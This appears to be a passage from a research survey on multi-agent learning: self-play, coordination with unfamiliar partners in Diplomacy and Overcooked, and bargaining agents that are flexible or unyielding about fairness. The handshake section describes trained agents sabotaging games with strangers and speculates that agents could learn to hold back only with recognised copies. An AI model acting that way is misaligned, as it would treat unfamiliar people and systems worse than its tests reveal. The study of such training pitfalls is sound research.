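The same group's next agents stayed closer to human play. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy τ to imitate people. They then gave each simulated player the objective

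u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

where u is the expected score from policy π, D is a standard measure of how far π departs from τ (the KL divergence), and λ sets the penalty for departing. If the other players' behavior stays fixed, the best policy chooses each action a with a probability proportional to τ(a)·exp(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose order B 1% of the time and order A otherwise, although B is worth 0.02 more. With λ at 0.1, the policy picks B only 1.2% of the time. At 0.01 it picks B 7% of the time, and at 0.001 it picks B practically always. The agents, called Diplodocus, assume that other players' λ varies between 0.0001 and 0.1, but after the opening turn they choose their own orders with λ at 0.0001. They therefore expect fairly human behavior from others while pursuing the score themselves.

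Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one AI agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the machine. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and Diplodocus-Low 26%, ranking first and third among the 43 participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and came 32nd. BRBot, trained as a best response to the imitation policy alone, averaged 23% and came sixth. The error margins of around four percentage points were too wide to separate BRBot clearly from Diplodocus. However, Diplodocus also led by ten points or more in a test against other AI agents.

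Three expert players reviewed anonymized games. One wrote that DORA didn't account for vindictiveness, and that as Turkey it kept playing as if Russia would not attack. Another found that Diplodocus-High kept proposing an alliance after the other player had declined it, and often tried to side with a player who was attacking it. These remarks are the closest the Diplomacy work comes to a test against a committed opponent, although the hostile neighbors could have changed course on any turn. They suggest that an agent can learn the conventions of human play from human data and still not recognize that a particular neighbor is hostile. But they are impressions from seven games per agent for each expert, and the experts disagreed sharply. Two thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest agent, while the third called it very weak.

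### When self-play comes with a guarantee

Self-play's best-known successes, such as chess and Go, are two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that self-play reaches an equilibrium in such a game, with strategy x for player 1, strategy y for player 2 and an expected payoff v for player 1. Player 2 can't gain by switching to another strategy y′. Since player 2's gains are player 1's losses, no switch can hurt player 1 either:

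u₁(x, y′) ≥ u₁(x, y) = v for every y′

Player 1 is therefore safe against any unfamiliar opponent, including one that commits to its strategy first. Self-play is safest in games like these, where an opponent gains no advantage by committing early. The guarantee requires a true equilibrium, though, and DORA only approximated one in the France–Austria game, which left it vulnerable to the exploiter.

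The demand game isn't zero-sum, because a failed deal hurts both sides. A 50–50 split can be an equilibrium between two restrained agents without protecting either one from a stranger who commits to demanding 60.

A third player removes the guarantee even if the payoffs always add up to zero. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a three-player vote between 0 and 1. Everyone gets nothing if the vote is unanimous. Otherwise, the two players in the majority get ½ each and the other loses 1. Self-play can settle on everyone choosing 0. If an agent trained this way then meets two opponents who always choose 1, it loses every round until it switches to 1.

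Ge and colleagues prove that in the worst case an agent can't secure an equal share in such symmetric games unless all its opponents use the same strategy and adapt only to a limited degree. The agent must also model them. Two voters who always choose 1 meet the conditions on opponents, and the agent can join them without losing anything. But going along with a stranger who demands 60 leaves the agent with 10 units less than an even split.

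MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, looked for larger games in which self-play is still safe. They start with *polymatrix games*, in which a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games with each of the others. They also require the payoffs in each two-player game to add up to a constant. Their three-player example shows that these conditions are not enough. Players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, and no player gains by changing its strategy alone. If player 1 attacked player 0 instead, for example, it would be exposed to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both attack player 0, player 0 loses in both of its two-player games.

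The missing condition is *subgame stability*: an equilibrium of the whole game must also be close to an equilibrium in every two-player part. MacQueen and Wright use γ for the most a player could gain by deviating in any one part. For games that aren't quite of this type, δ is the largest difference between a player's payoff in the real game and in a nearby constant-sum polymatrix game. In a game with n players, new opponents can then reduce an agent's payoff by at most

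(n − 1)γ + 2δ

In three-player Leduc poker, δ and γ were low among strategies learned in separate self-play runs, averaging 0.009 and 0.004, which gives a bound on losses of about 0.026. The bounds were around two and a half times the largest actual losses, but they covered only opponents trained by the same algorithm, not opponents trying to cause harm. δ and γ were much higher in a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game known for incompatible conventions.

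The bound is useless for the demand game. Payoffs add up to 100 after a deal and 0 after a failure, so any constant-sum approximation must misstate some player's payoff by at least 25. With δ at 25, the formula allows a loss of 50, the agent's entire expected payoff.

Another approach is to let the policies coordinate. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) introduced Joint PSRO, which computes one probability distribution over combinations of all the players' policies. MacQueen and Wright make the general point that coordination learned this way may depend on a history that the training partners share but a newcomer lacks.

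### Later tests with strangers

Agents from separate runs have since failed together in the cooking game Overcooked and in bargaining games. But self-play doesn't always produce habits that work only with training partners. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that driving agents from five seeds succeeded about as often with each other as with their own partners. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that agents trained by IPPO, a standard independent-learning method, coped with new teammates about as well as agents whose teammates were deliberately rotated during training. These results fit the contrast between laser tag and apple gathering, since the loss seems to depend on how many incompatible ways of playing a game allows. A demand game allows many, because any division of the 100 units can be stable if both sides expect it.

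Language models may be less prone to developing habits that only work with copies of themselves, perhaps because they learn from much the same human text. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points at Hanabi when playing with copies of itself, and o4-mini averaged 11.3 with copies of itself. Teams of o4-mini models with one Grok 3 Mini scored between the two. The paper calls this evidence preliminary, and it comes from a game in which all players want the same outcome.

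Replacing self-play with a few fixed opponents can make agents generalize worse. *MARSHAL* (2025) trained language models on strategic games, either by self-play or against fixed expert opponents, and the models trained against fixed opponents did significantly worse on games outside their training. This test changed the game as well as the opponent, but the result still suggests caution about training restraint against a single scripted aggressive opponent.

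Larger pools of partners have limits too. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) tested ten separately trained copies of each kind of agent with unseen partners from four families, over 96,000 episodes in all. Agents from two common population-based methods did well or badly depending on which procedure had produced the partner. This wasn't true of agents that had practiced with slow, inconsistent partners, and they lost nothing when paired with competent ones. However, they had an advantage because only they had trained with partners from the slow and inconsistent family. The result suggests that a developer who makes every training partner by the same recipe, such as fine-tuning for restraint, can't make up for the lack of variety by producing more partners.

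## Overcooked: training with a population of partners

Much of the research on pools of training partners uses a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. Both cooks receive the same reward, so neither has anything to gain from an ultimatum, though an unfamiliar partner may be clumsy or have different habits.

### The shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built the version of Overcooked that later studies adopted. A cook puts three onions in a pot, waits 20 time steps, puts the soup in a dish and delivers it, which earns both players 20 points. In Coordination Ring, one of five kitchens, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other unless they go around it in the same direction. In Forced Coordination, they stand in separate rooms and neither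 can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter is faster than carrying them around it.

Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing together, split the recordings in half and trained one imitation model on each half. One model served as a training partner, and the other, the "proxy human", stood in for people during tests. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with themselves but struggled to match a model that imitated human play when paired with the proxy human. Agents that had trained with the first imitation model did much better with the proxy human. Population-based training didn't help, but the population had only three members, and the procedure kept replacing its worst member with an altered copy of its best.

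Sixty people then each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation model outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly tied with the better of them in the other two. The gap was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the agents' habits.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction. When a person came the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The agents behaved much like committed counterparts because their training partners had never gone the other way, although the agents had made no commitment and nobody had trained them to refuse to give way. The agent trained with the imitation model took the shorter path when carrying a plate, even with a person in the way, but tended to follow the person's choice of route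 when carrying onions.

The study also included some hostile partners by accident. Many participants made no attempt to cook and instead got in the agent's way, apparently to find out what would make it fail. Carroll and colleagues excluded those games from their main analysis, which left out 41 games in all. The advantage of training with a human model was less certain when the excluded games were included, as the human-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

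### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, dispensed with the human recordings. Their method, *Fictitious Co-Play* (FCP), has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed. Because the runs are independent, they can settle on different conventions, such as clockwise or counterclockwise.
2. Save three copies, or checkpoints, of each agent: one before any training, one when it reaches half its final reward, and one at the end. The early copies serve as unskilled partners.
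3. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from these 96 copies. The copies no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The first two steps make up the first stage. The third produces an approximate best response to the pool.

Strouse and colleagues removed the checkpoints to test what they contributed. They also varied the size of the partners' neural networks and whether the networks had memory. The table gives the average number of soups each pair delivered per game.

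| Test partner | Full FCP | No checkpoints | No checkpoints, varied networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Self-play agents of varied skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The agent trained without checkpoints had 32 expert partners that had learned their habits independently, but with the human model it delivered less than half as many soups as the agent trained with checkpoints. Adding more seeds brought diminishing returns. Agents trained with the full method delivered 8.4 soups with four seeds, 10.6 with 32 and 10.8 with 128.

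In the human study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and earned ten cents per soup. After every two games, they said which partner they preferred. Teams with an FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population or with a human imitation model. People also preferred FCP to each of these agents, though its advantage over the one trained with a human imitation model was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). One participant said that some partners moved around them while others got "stuck" until the participant stepped aside.

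In the 100-unit demand game, FCP would preserve some committed opponents that disappear in self-play. A third of its pool would be untrained agents, some of which would lock in demands at random. The new agent would keep meeting locked demands long after the other partners had learned restraint. But like other fixed partners, the untrained agents would teach it to give in. Researchers have since kept similar buffers of past agents when training language models to cooperate.

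### Handshakes

FCP relies on chance to produce different conventions, but Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023) tried to produce them deliberately in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*. They treated two conventions as different if agents trained in them scored badly together, not if the agents merely moved differently, since two cooks who take different routes to the same pot may still work well together. The researchers trained each new convention to score well with itself and badly with the earlier ones.

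Agents can satisfy that objective by sabotage. Suppose a cook begins every game by leaving a plate in an odd place, and its regular partner always picks the plate up. If the plate stays there, the partner must be a stranger, so the cook stops working. Sarkar and colleagues call such a signal a *handshake*. It barely lowers the regular pair's score, because the partner always moves the plate and the cook keeps working. The pair's convention may otherwise be nearly identical to the stranger's, but the low score when the cook and the stranger play together makes the two conventions look different.

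*Mixed-play* makes the signal unreliable. Each episode starts with moves drawn at random from self-play and from play with the earlier convention. At a random moment, without notice, the episode switches to ordinary self-play, and the agent trains only on what follows. An agent that sees an untouched plate may therefore be about to play with its regular partner for full reward.

The full method, CoMeDi, maximizes

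J(self-play) − α J(cross-play) + β J(mixed-play)

where each J is an expected score, and α and β are weights. Suppose that continuing to cook after a failed handshake would earn R points with either partner. If cross-play reaches that situation with probability c and mixed-play with probability m, cooking adds R(βm − αc) to the objective. Sabotage therefore pays whenever αc exceeds βm, and a large enough β removes the incentive.

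Sarkar and colleagues varied β in Balance Beam, a small game in which two players on a line of five spaces try to land on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty, so an agent trying to score well has no reason to do it.

| Mixed-play weight β | Score with own partner | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Cross-play games with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
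| 0 | 1.62 | 16% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0% | 24% |

A perfect score is 2. Without mixed-play, the agents sabotaged some games with strangers. Too much mixed-play often led to a second convention that reproduced the first.

Sarkar and colleagues then trained an agent on a pool of eight CoMeDi conventions and tested it with 25 people in Coordination Ring. It scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for an agent whose pool came from the same method without mixed-play, and 2.08 for a self-play agent. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25.

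Commitment restraint could similarly depend on the agent recognizing its partner. Restrained copies of an agent might all open with a similar phrase or a small concession, and the agent might learn to hold back only after seeing it. Tests among copies would not reveal this, because every copy would give the signal. Sarkar and colleagues' agents had a direct incentive to sabotage strangers, which ordinary restraint training lacks. But developers could accidentally create a similar incentive if they rewarded restraint among copies and, in other episodes, rewarded the agent for beating aggressive bargainers. The agent would then earn the most reward by telling the two kinds of partner apart, and it could mistake an unfamiliar but reasonable counterpart for an aggressive one.

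A bargaining version of mixed-play might begin with several turns of threats and then replace the threatening counterpart with a restrained one. The agent could then no longer treat a threat as proof that restraint had stopped working. This works for aggression that the other side can take back. But once a counterpart has irrevocably locked in a demand for 60, replacing the counterpart can't return the game to ordinary bargaining, so the agent would still need separate practice at responding to locked demands.

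### How much of the problem is unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues had considered the simpler explanation that training with the human imitation model helped only because its erratic behavior exposed the agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that unfamiliar situations accounted for much of the difficulty.

They trained ten self-play agents from different seeds. For comparison, they trained ten more with varied starting points. At intervals they paired these agents with one another, saved every tenth state of play, and used the saved states as starting points for later self-play. No agent trained with a partner from another run.

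| Kitchen | Standard, own partner | Standard, other runs | Varied starts, own partner | Varied starts, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In the Counter Circuit kitchen, a standard agent lost nearly two thirds of its score when paired with partners from other training runs. An agent trained with varied starting points lost about a quarter. In two other kitchens, even the standard agent lost almost nothing, similar to the apple-gathering result in the joint-policy correlation tests.

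Mixed-play uses nearly the same idea, since it also makes agents resume self-play from positions that unfamiliar partners create. Learning to carry on from such positions is what the developers wanted in Overcooked, but in the demand game, practice from positions just after a lock-in would only teach an agent to accept.

Gessler and colleagues concluded that the original kitchens were a poor test of coordination. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) adds that those kitchens allow only one recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go. In the new game, OvercookedV2, some layouts show the recipe to just one cook, who has to convey it to the other. In one of these, self-play agents scored 194 with their own partners and −30 with agents from other runs. Varied starting points raised the score with agents from other runs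 only to −12. FCP raised it to 23 but scored just 95 with its own partners, and none of the methods Gessler and colleagues tested closed the gap.

### New partners in new kitchens

Self-play agents can become much better at working with unfamiliar partners without training with any. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained agents by self-play across a huge range of randomly generated kitchens. These agents did better with partners from other runs than FCP agents did, even in kitchens where only the FCP agents had trained, and the FCP agents scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

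Jha and colleagues also tested their agent with people in two of the original kitchens, with 40 participants in each. It outscored FCP but not E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner and trains the agent to predict its actions. Participants nevertheless rated Jha and colleagues' agent more adaptable and less frustrating. It collided with them less often and got out of their way even when doing so lost points. Jha and colleagues suggest that its readiness to adapt lowered the score when people played poorly. A hard bargainer could exploit a similar readiness, even though participants liked it here.

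In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined varied kitchens with varied partners. They trained a pool of self-play agents across many kitchens, kept early and middle checkpoints as FCP does, and trained a new agent with the pool. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some expectation of what its partner will do. In a simpler task, where two players must meet at one of two goals, Jha and colleagues' method earned about half as much as the new method when both the partner and the goal locations were unfamiliar.

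The new agent outscored FCP, CoMeDi, Jha and colleagues' method and two others when playing with 73 people in two Overcooked kitchens. It had never trained in either kitchen. This November 2026 result is among the strongest so far for cooperation with unfamiliar people, but the comparison did not include E3T, which had outscored Jha and colleagues' agent. The new agent's internal state also contained information about its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was well trained but in a different pot when its partner was a novice, so that at least one soup would get started. Zhang and colleagues caution that this information reflects general skill more than a particular partner's intentions.

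*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) reports that an agent adjusting to its partner's skill and style earned 22% to 47% more than a competing method, HiPT, when playing with people.

Average scores can hide partners with whom an agent fails completely. *PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) had a language model describe distinct ways of playing, such as specializing in carrying onions, and turn each description into a program. The researchers trained an agent with these programs and tested it with scripted partners that the language model had never seen. In Overcooked, each training run's score with its worst test partner averaged 31.2 for the PopGen agent, 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for both self-play and FCP. The PopGen scores varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6, and the method barely beat CoMeDi in one of the three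 other games.

### When following the partner is always right

An agent trained with partners that each follow one fixed convention learns to follow its partner's convention. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) argue in *ConventionPlay* that such an agent "defers unconditionally", even to a poor convention, because it has never met a partner that could change. They added training partners that can adapt to some conventions but not others. To score well with these partners, an agent has to test which conventions its partner can adapt to, lead it to the best of them, and follow if the partner can't change. They report that, when paired with adaptable partners, their agents found better conventions than agents trained with existing methods.

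The same skill would help in the demand game, where an agent needs to know whether a stranger who asks for 60 can still accept 50. But a cook who can switch to a better convention gains by doing so, because both cooks earn more, while a flexible bargainer may gain by pretending to be unable to accept less. An agent that had learned to probe with only honest partners could mistake this bluff for a real lock-in.

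All the partners in these pools share the agent's reward. If a cook will only walk clockwise, the agent does best by walking clockwise too, which also gives the cook the highest reward its habit allows. In the demand game, by contrast, giving way reduces the agent's share and encourages larger demands. Adding more seeds, skill levels and conventions to the pool doesn't introduce this problem, because a cook that carried out a threat to ruin the soup would lose as much as its partner.

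Using the same methods in a game with separate payoffs could even make capitulation more likely. Teiletche and colleagues trained their agent more often with the partners it scored worst with, so that it would not neglect them. In the demand game, the agent earns less with committed partners than with restrained ones even when it accepts their demands, so this sampling rule would keep pairing it with committed partners and give it extra practice at giving in.

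## Asymmetric bargaining games: flexible agents and unyielding ones

Two agents that both want a fair deal can still fail to make one if they disagree about which deal is fair. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained agents separately on games with several fair outcomes and then paired them. Some agents could switch between norms of fairness, while others had a single fixed norm. The fixed-norm agents are committed counterparts, which the laser tag, Diplomacy and Overcooked experiments lacked.

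### Two fair answers to one game

In the game of Bach or Stravinsky, which older texts call the battle of the sexes, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Stastny and colleagues used the version below, with player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

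Once both players have chosen the same concert, neither gains by switching alone. Both of these outcomes are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative helps one player without hurting the other. But player 1 prefers Bach and player 2 prefers Stravinsky.

A *welfare function* scores an outcome for the pair as a whole. Utilitarian welfare is the sum of the payoffs and selects Bach, by 5 to 4. Egalitarian welfare is the worse-off player's payoff and selects Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. Nash welfare is the product of the payoffs, which is 4 for either concert. Choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both players can see gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, for a higher product of 4.5.

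If one player is utilitarian and the other egalitarian, they go to different concerts and get nothing. This happens even when player 1 is the egalitarian and player 2 the utilitarian, in which case each insists on the concert the other prefers. Stastny and colleagues call this *normative disagreement*, and it can occur even when neither player is selfish.

Symmetric games are easier. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the two players' payoffs leaves the score unchanged. If Bach paid 3 and 2 while Stravinsky paid 2 and 3, every impartial function would recommend a coin toss. Impartiality also excludes some lopsided outcomes. Suppose one equilibrium pays 15 and 10 and another pays 1 and 11. Player 2 prefers the second, but an impartial function scores it the same as 11 and 1, which is worse for both players than 15 and 10. An agent can therefore allow for several views of fairness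 without accepting everything the other side might want.

### Tit-for-tat with a choice of norm

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, suits the prisoner's dilemma because each move there is either cooperation or defection. In most games, nobody labels the moves. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted the idea with an algorithm called *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*:

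1. Train a pair of cooperative policies that together earn the most total reward, and a separate policy for punishment.
2. During play, compare the partner's actual move with the one that the cooperative policy would have made, and record any gain from deviating as a debit.
3. If the debit indicates defection, simulate play ahead to decide how long to punish, then go back to cooperating.

Stastny and colleagues let the cooperative policies maximize any welfare function, not just total reward. They also made the punishment harsher by having it minimize the partner's reward. They calculated the debit from immediate rewards because long simulations were noisy enough to make the agent detect defection where there was none.

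Their agents used either utilitarian welfare or an inequity-averse function, which subtracts a penalty for the gap between the players' recent rewards. In a single round of the concert game, the inequity-averse function gives Bach 5 − 3β and Stravinsky 4, where β is the weight of the penalty, so it favors Stravinsky if β is above a third. The researchers also trained agents with LOLA, the opponent-shaping algorithm, which has no stated welfare function but may still settle on an outcome that one of these functions would select.

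### Fair-minded agents in cross-play

The experiments covered four games. The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious form of cooperation. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if it is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points, so the pair does best when each player collects only their own color.

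The other two were bargaining games, the repeated concert game and a modified Coin Game. In the modified Coin Game, two coins appear at once. Both players must step on one coin together to collect it, which earns the highest total payoff but benefits one player more. A single player can collect the other coin. A utilitarian pair always takes the shared coin, while an inequity-averse pair sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a solo coin.

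To compare games with different payoffs, the researchers calculated a normalized score:

score = max over w of [w(outcome) − w(failure)] / [w(best) − w(failure)]

Here w ranges over the welfare functions in the experiment, and "failure" is the outcome when cooperation breaks down. In the concert game, a pair scores 1 if they always meet at Bach or always meet at Stravinsky, and 0.5 if they meet at Bach half the time and otherwise miss each other. The score therefore measures whether a pair cooperated but not who gave way. The joint-policy correlation matrix had the same limitation in laser tag.

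In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated as they had with their own partners. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they didn't. LOLA agents always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the concert game some runs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate. Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would have the same problem in the symmetric version, since nothing in it makes separate runs choose the same outcome.

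The researchers partly created the contrast in norms by discarding utilitarian tit-for-tat agents that had learned to meet at Stravinsky. In the modified Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs were egalitarian, and the few labeled utilitarian were only a little closer to the utilitarian outcome, so mixing the two groups did little extra harm.

Tit-for-tat agents failed differently in the two bargaining games. In the concert game, an agent did not treat its partner's choice of the other concert as defection, but it had no other way to respond, so the two kept choosing different concerts. In the modified Coin Game, agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at a fair outcome for defection and punished it.

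An appendix proves that such misunderstandings can become permanent. Suppose each player follows its preferred norm and punishes any deviation forever. In the concert game, player 1's harshest punishment is to choose Bach every time, and player 2's is to choose Stravinsky every time. Each player would make the same moves if it were simply insisting on its own norm. Both then get nothing for the rest of the game. This is close to collapse, because both players end up locked into retaliation, although neither began with any restraint. Training would not reveal the flaw, because jointly trained partners never deviate.

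### Agents that can change norms

Stastny and colleagues call a policy *norm-adaptive* if it can follow different norms in different circumstances. Their example gives tit-for-tat a set of welfare functions:

1. Start with one function from the set, either at random or by preference.
2. If the partner appears to be following a different welfare function, draw again from the set.
3. If the partner is really defecting, punish it as before.

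The order matters, because checking for disagreement first prevents the agent from punishing a partner that merely has another view of fairness.

Two agents that each accept either concert and pick one at random with equal probability match on half their attempts, so they average one failed attempt before settling. The researchers' training episodes for this game lasted 20 rounds, so if an attempt takes one round, the disagreement takes up about 5% of the episode. In their tests of the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets of welfare functions did not overlap.

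The appendix gives these normalized scores for the modified Coin Game. The rows show what one player would accept and the columns what the other would.

| | Utilitarian only | Inequity-averse only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Making one agent flexible was enough to raise the worst pairing from 0.12 to 0.69 when that agent was the column player, and to 0.91 when it was the row player.

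The same two norms gave 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 in the other, probably because the shared coin favors the row player. When the row player is utilitarian and its partner is inequity-averse, the partner sometimes takes a solo coin to even things up, and the row player punishes it. With the norms reversed, the disadvantaged player never takes the solo coin, so there is nothing to punish. If this is right, the low score came from a fair-minded agent punishing its partner for trying to reduce inequality.

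Stastny and colleagues say that replacing a single norm with a set that includes it leaves neither player worse off. But in the table, when two utilitarian agents already agreed, making the column player flexible lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.69. The flexible player may have started with the wrong norm or switched unnecessarily. The table has no error margins, so the drop could also be noise.

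### Why insisting pays

An agent open to both norms ends up following whichever one its counterpart insists on. Suppose two developers each decide, before deployment, whether their agent will accept either concert or only the one it prefers. If the agents settle immediately, and two flexible agents end up at each concert equally often, the average payoffs per round are:

| | Player 2 accepts either | Player 2 accepts only Stravinsky |
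|---|---|---|
| Player 1 accepts either | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| Player 1 accepts only Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers' choice between flexible and unyielding agents is a game of chicken. Each developer gains by building an unyielding agent if the chance that the other has built one is below one in three. Flexible agents can resolve a disagreement once they meet, but this gives each developer a reason to remove the flexibility beforehand and let the other side know.

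The flexible agent's behavior is a limited form of capitulation. It only ever draws from its own set, so it never agrees to play for an outcome that none of its norms recommends. Its payoff once the two have settled is at least

min over w in W of Vᵢ(w)

where W is the set and Vᵢ(w) is what player i gets when both follow norm w. That floor is 2 for player 1 in the concert game and 1 for player 2. In the game with payoffs of 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, an agent with utilitarian and egalitarian norms would refuse to play for the second outcome, and it would sacrifice only 1 point by refusing.

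An agent that accepts fewer norms holds out for a larger minimum share but fails to reach a deal more often, so the choice of norms matters greatly. In the 60–40 demand game, an egalitarian agent would refuse the stranger's demand for 60 and lose the 40 it would have received, whereas a utilitarian agent would not object even to a demand for 95, because every split adds up to 100.

The agent can also be flexible but slow to give way. Suppose player 1 redraws its choice after every missed round and faces a player 2 that always chooses Stravinsky. If player 1 is equally likely to draw Bach or Stravinsky, they miss about one round in 20, and player 2 earns about 38 over the episode. If player 1 draws Bach nine times in ten, they miss about eight rounds and player 2 earns 24. At 19 times in 20, they miss about 12 rounds and player 2 earns under 16. Player 2 could have earned about 20 by going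 along with Bach, so it no longer gains by insisting on Stravinsky. However, player 1 also earns under 16 against an opponent that can only play Stravinsky, when agreeing quickly would have earned it 38.

Stastny and colleagues argue that some tradeoff of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose each norm is an equilibrium when both players follow it, and each player follows the norm it prefers. Player 1 then gets no more from the clash than it would by following player 2's norm, because otherwise that norm would not be an equilibrium, and the same holds for player 2. In the concert game, this caps player 1's payoff at 2 and player 2's at 1. They state the cap for any mismatch of norms, but the equilibrium argument establishes it only for this case. Every efficient outcome gives at least one player more than its cap, so a policy that cooperates efficiently with both kinds of partner can't belong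 to an equilibrium. If player 1 is willing to switch to Stravinsky for a partner that insists, a partner that had been going along with Bach gains by insisting too.

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets both goals for future agents: they should resist exploitation while keeping disputes about fairness from destroying cooperation. The appendix result implies that an agent must give up some of one to get more of the other, at least while a clash costs as much as it does here. (Safe Pareto improvements are partly an attempt to lower that cost.)

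### What the agents had to know

The tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards, both in training and afterwards. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because people have reasons to misstate their preferences. A false statement could also defeat the protection that a limited set of norms provides. In the game with payoffs of 15 and 10 or 1 and 11, suppose player 2 claims that the first outcome is worth only 0.5 to it. The second outcome then maximizes egalitarian welfare, because its minimum payoff is 1 rather than 0.5. Player 1's agent would accept 1 point instead of 15 and classify the result as fair.

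The researchers also assumed that developers would be reasonable enough to accept a fair coin toss in a symmetric game. They wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching rule by hand, so the experiments don't show that training produces this flexibility or preserves it under pressure. They suggest training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use. They also note that agents may disagree about facts, which no choice of welfare function would settle.

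Even with honest rewards, player 1 may not know whether a partner that keeps choosing Stravinsky can't change or is just holding out. Giving way to a partner that would have yielded earns player 1 2 points a round instead of 4, and holding out against one that can't yield earns it 0 instead of 2. Either mistake loses 2 points a round, and randomizing lowers the expected loss in one case only by raising it in the other.

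In *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) found a similar tradeoff when an agent has an unreliable guess about its opponent's strategy. Their simplest case is matching pennies, a zero-sum game in which player 1 wins 1 point if two coins match and loses 1 if they don't. They measure how far a strategy falls short of the best possible payoff, both when the guess is right and when it is as wrong as possible. Trusting the guess completely gives a shortfall of 0 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, while ignoring it gives 1 in both cases. No strategy can bring the sum of the two shortfalls below 2. They prove related bounds for general payoffs, but not for opponents who choose how stubborn to be after studying the agent.

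*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how to calculate the highest total welfare that players can reach at a given level of exploitability. The calculation chooses a joint strategy for all players, so it doesn't cover agents that were trained separately.

### Later experiments

Negotiation agents have since shown the same pattern as the developers' game of chicken. *Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) trained dialogue agents by reinforcement learning with different rewards and training partners, then ran 388 conversations for each pairing. Selfish agents whose training partners had seldom walked away tended to exploit agents trained with a fairness reward. When two of these selfish agents met, they often got stuck for 20 messages or more, and both scored very poorly. The best agent overall had a selfish reward and had trained with a selfish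 partner, and both it and its partners did well. This suggests that practice with partners who may leave can make an agent less rigid, although walking away is a milder threat than a locked-in demand.

*LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) found a similar result by assigning personalities to language models. When disagreeable agents made a deal with agreeable ones, they took large shares of $100, but disagreeable agents reached no agreements with each other.

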